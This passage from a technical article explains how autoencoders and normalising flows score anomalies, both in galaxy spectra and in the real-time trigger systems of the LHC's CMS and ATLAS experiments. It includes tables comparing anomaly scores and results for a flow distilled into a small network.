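In one recording of the word "cat", the mispronounced vowel received a higher likelihood than the correct one, and only pure noise stood out. Over the whole dataset, the likelihood still ranks errors correctly more often than not, though weakly, unlike the near-total reversal of CIFAR-10 against SVHN. All the flow's scores are far below the 0.915 reached by a method based on speech recognition.

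A VAE's reconstruction error can have the opposite bias, towards whatever is large or sharp. In *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, Ortiz and Boquien (2025) trained VAEs on 728,133 galaxy spectra, each a list of brightness values at 3,773 wavelengths. The squared error tended to flag glitches from cosmic rays or the instrument, and strong emission lines, which are uncommon but mostly come from well-known kinds of galaxy. They reduced this bias by ignoring the common lines and the largest 3% of errors. They did not compare the VAEs with a flow, but their results show that using a reconstruction score also requires deciding which differences matter.

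### Autoencoder triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, produces 40 million bunch crossings per second, each a burst of proton collisions, and its detectors cannot store them all. A first-stage filter, the Level-1 trigger, runs on programmable chips called FPGAs and discards about 99.75% of these events within a few microseconds. Physicists traditionally write its rules for processes they expect, so it may permanently discard an unforeseen kind of event. The CMS and ATLAS experiments have therefore added anomaly detectors, all of them autoencoders of some kind.

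CMS runs two anomaly detectors in its Level-1 trigger, AXOL1TL and CICADA. AXOL1TL is a VAE that receives up to 19 reconstructed objects, such as muons and jets (sprays of particles), and takes about 50 nanoseconds, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). CICADA is a small network that imitates the score of a larger autoencoder. It scores an 18 × 14 map of energy deposits in about 100 nanoseconds. Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that the two detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024, and that the events no other rule had selected took up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate. AXOL1TL's selections overlapped little with those of the regular rules, according to *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024).

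Time limits affect the choice of score. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (Cohen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares five scores from a VAE with n inputs and d latent variables. The encoder returns a mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j for each latent variable j.

| Score | Formula | Needs the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)² | Yes |
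| Training loss | (1 − β) · reconstruction error + β · KL term | Yes |
| KL term | ½ Σ (σ_j² + μ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²) | No |
| Squared latent mean | Σ μ_j² | No |
| Latent spread | (1/d) Σ (σ_j − 1) | No |

The last three leave out the decoder, but they miss inputs that lie off its surface and have an ordinary code, like point A in the linear example. The earlier versions of AXOL1TL still used the squared latent mean. Its fifth version, from 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error instead and adds a separate feature extractor, according to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. At the same event rate, it catches a larger share of events than the fourth version did for most simulated new particles. Vami's description, in which only the encoder runs, fits the versions that took the 2024 data. ATLAS's detector, GELATO, also keeps only the encoder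 at Level-1, where it currently selects one event per second, with a target of 500.

Cohen and colleagues tested the five scores on simulated images of jets, with jets from quarks and gluons as normal data and jets from heavier particles as anomalies. At a threshold that let through one normal jet in 1,000, the encoder-only scores often caught more anomalies than the reconstruction error did, although their AUROC was often lower. A trigger can use only the strictest thresholds, but the AUROC covers all of them, so the score with the highest AUROC may not be the best one for a trigger. The best encoder-only score also depended on how the researchers scaled the pixels.

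*Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) describes autoencoders of various latent sizes, each with a threshold that let through one background event in 400. Those with smaller latent spaces separated signal from background more stably.

### A flow small enough for the trigger

A flow with millions of parameters is too large for these chips. Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, transferred its score to a small network in four steps:

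1. Train a RealNVP with 2.6 million parameters on 2.8 million simulated events of known kinds, each described by 57 numbers.
2. Compute the negative log-likelihood of each event and convert it to a measure of rarity. An event that scores higher than 99.9% of the training events gets a value of about 3, and one that scores higher than 99.99% gets about 4.
3. Train an ordinary network with 7,937 parameters to predict this value directly from the 57 numbers.
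4. Retrain the small network with 8-bit arithmetic and convert it into a circuit.

The circuit takes 52 nanoseconds, and versions with 3-bit or 4-bit arithmetic take 27. Abson and colleagues tested the small network on simulated decays of four hypothetical particles and compared it with a VAE and a continuous flow from an earlier study on the same data. The last two columns show the share of signal events flagged at a threshold that also flags one normal event in 100,000.

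| Simulated signal | VAE (AUROC) | Continuous flow (AUROC) | Small network (AUROC) | VAE (share caught) | Small network (share caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral particle to four leptons | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Charged particle to a tau and a neutrino | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Leptoquark to a b quark and a tau | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Neutral particle to two taus | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.04% | 0.05% |

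The flow's advantage is large in AUROC but modest at the threshold that a trigger might use. Only 20 of the two million normal test events pass that threshold, so the last two columns are imprecise. Even 0.05% of a signal is 50 times the share that a random selection of the same size would keep. The two measures can also diverge for one model. When Abson and colleagues compressed the small network further, its AUROC on the four-lepton signal fell by only about 0.01, but the share caught at one false alarm in 10,000 fell from 7.5% to 0.6%.

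The VAE in this table does not represent VAEs well. It comes from a study that focused on the continuous flow, and Cohen and colleagues' results show that performance depends heavily on the choice of anomaly score. The data may also suit likelihood scores unusually well. Each event has slots for 18 objects, and the simulation fills unused slots with zeros, so an event with few particles is a simple input. Flows tend to assign higher likelihood to simple inputs, which would help here because a decay into four leptons fills more slots than most ordinary events do. All these tests used simulated events, and no flow has yet run in the trigger.

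Flows have, however, been used in searches of stored data. Vami describes a CMS search for pairs of unusual jets that used five methods on the same collisions. One scored jets by a VAE's reconstruction error. Another, CATHODE, trained a flow on events outside a chosen range of masses, used it to generate artificial background events inside that range, and trained a classifier to tell these from the real ones. Such a classifier in effect estimates a ratio of two densities. In simulations, both methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. None of the five methods found an excess above three standard deviations. The largest was 2.9, from a variant of CATHODE, and the VAE's largest was 2.3.
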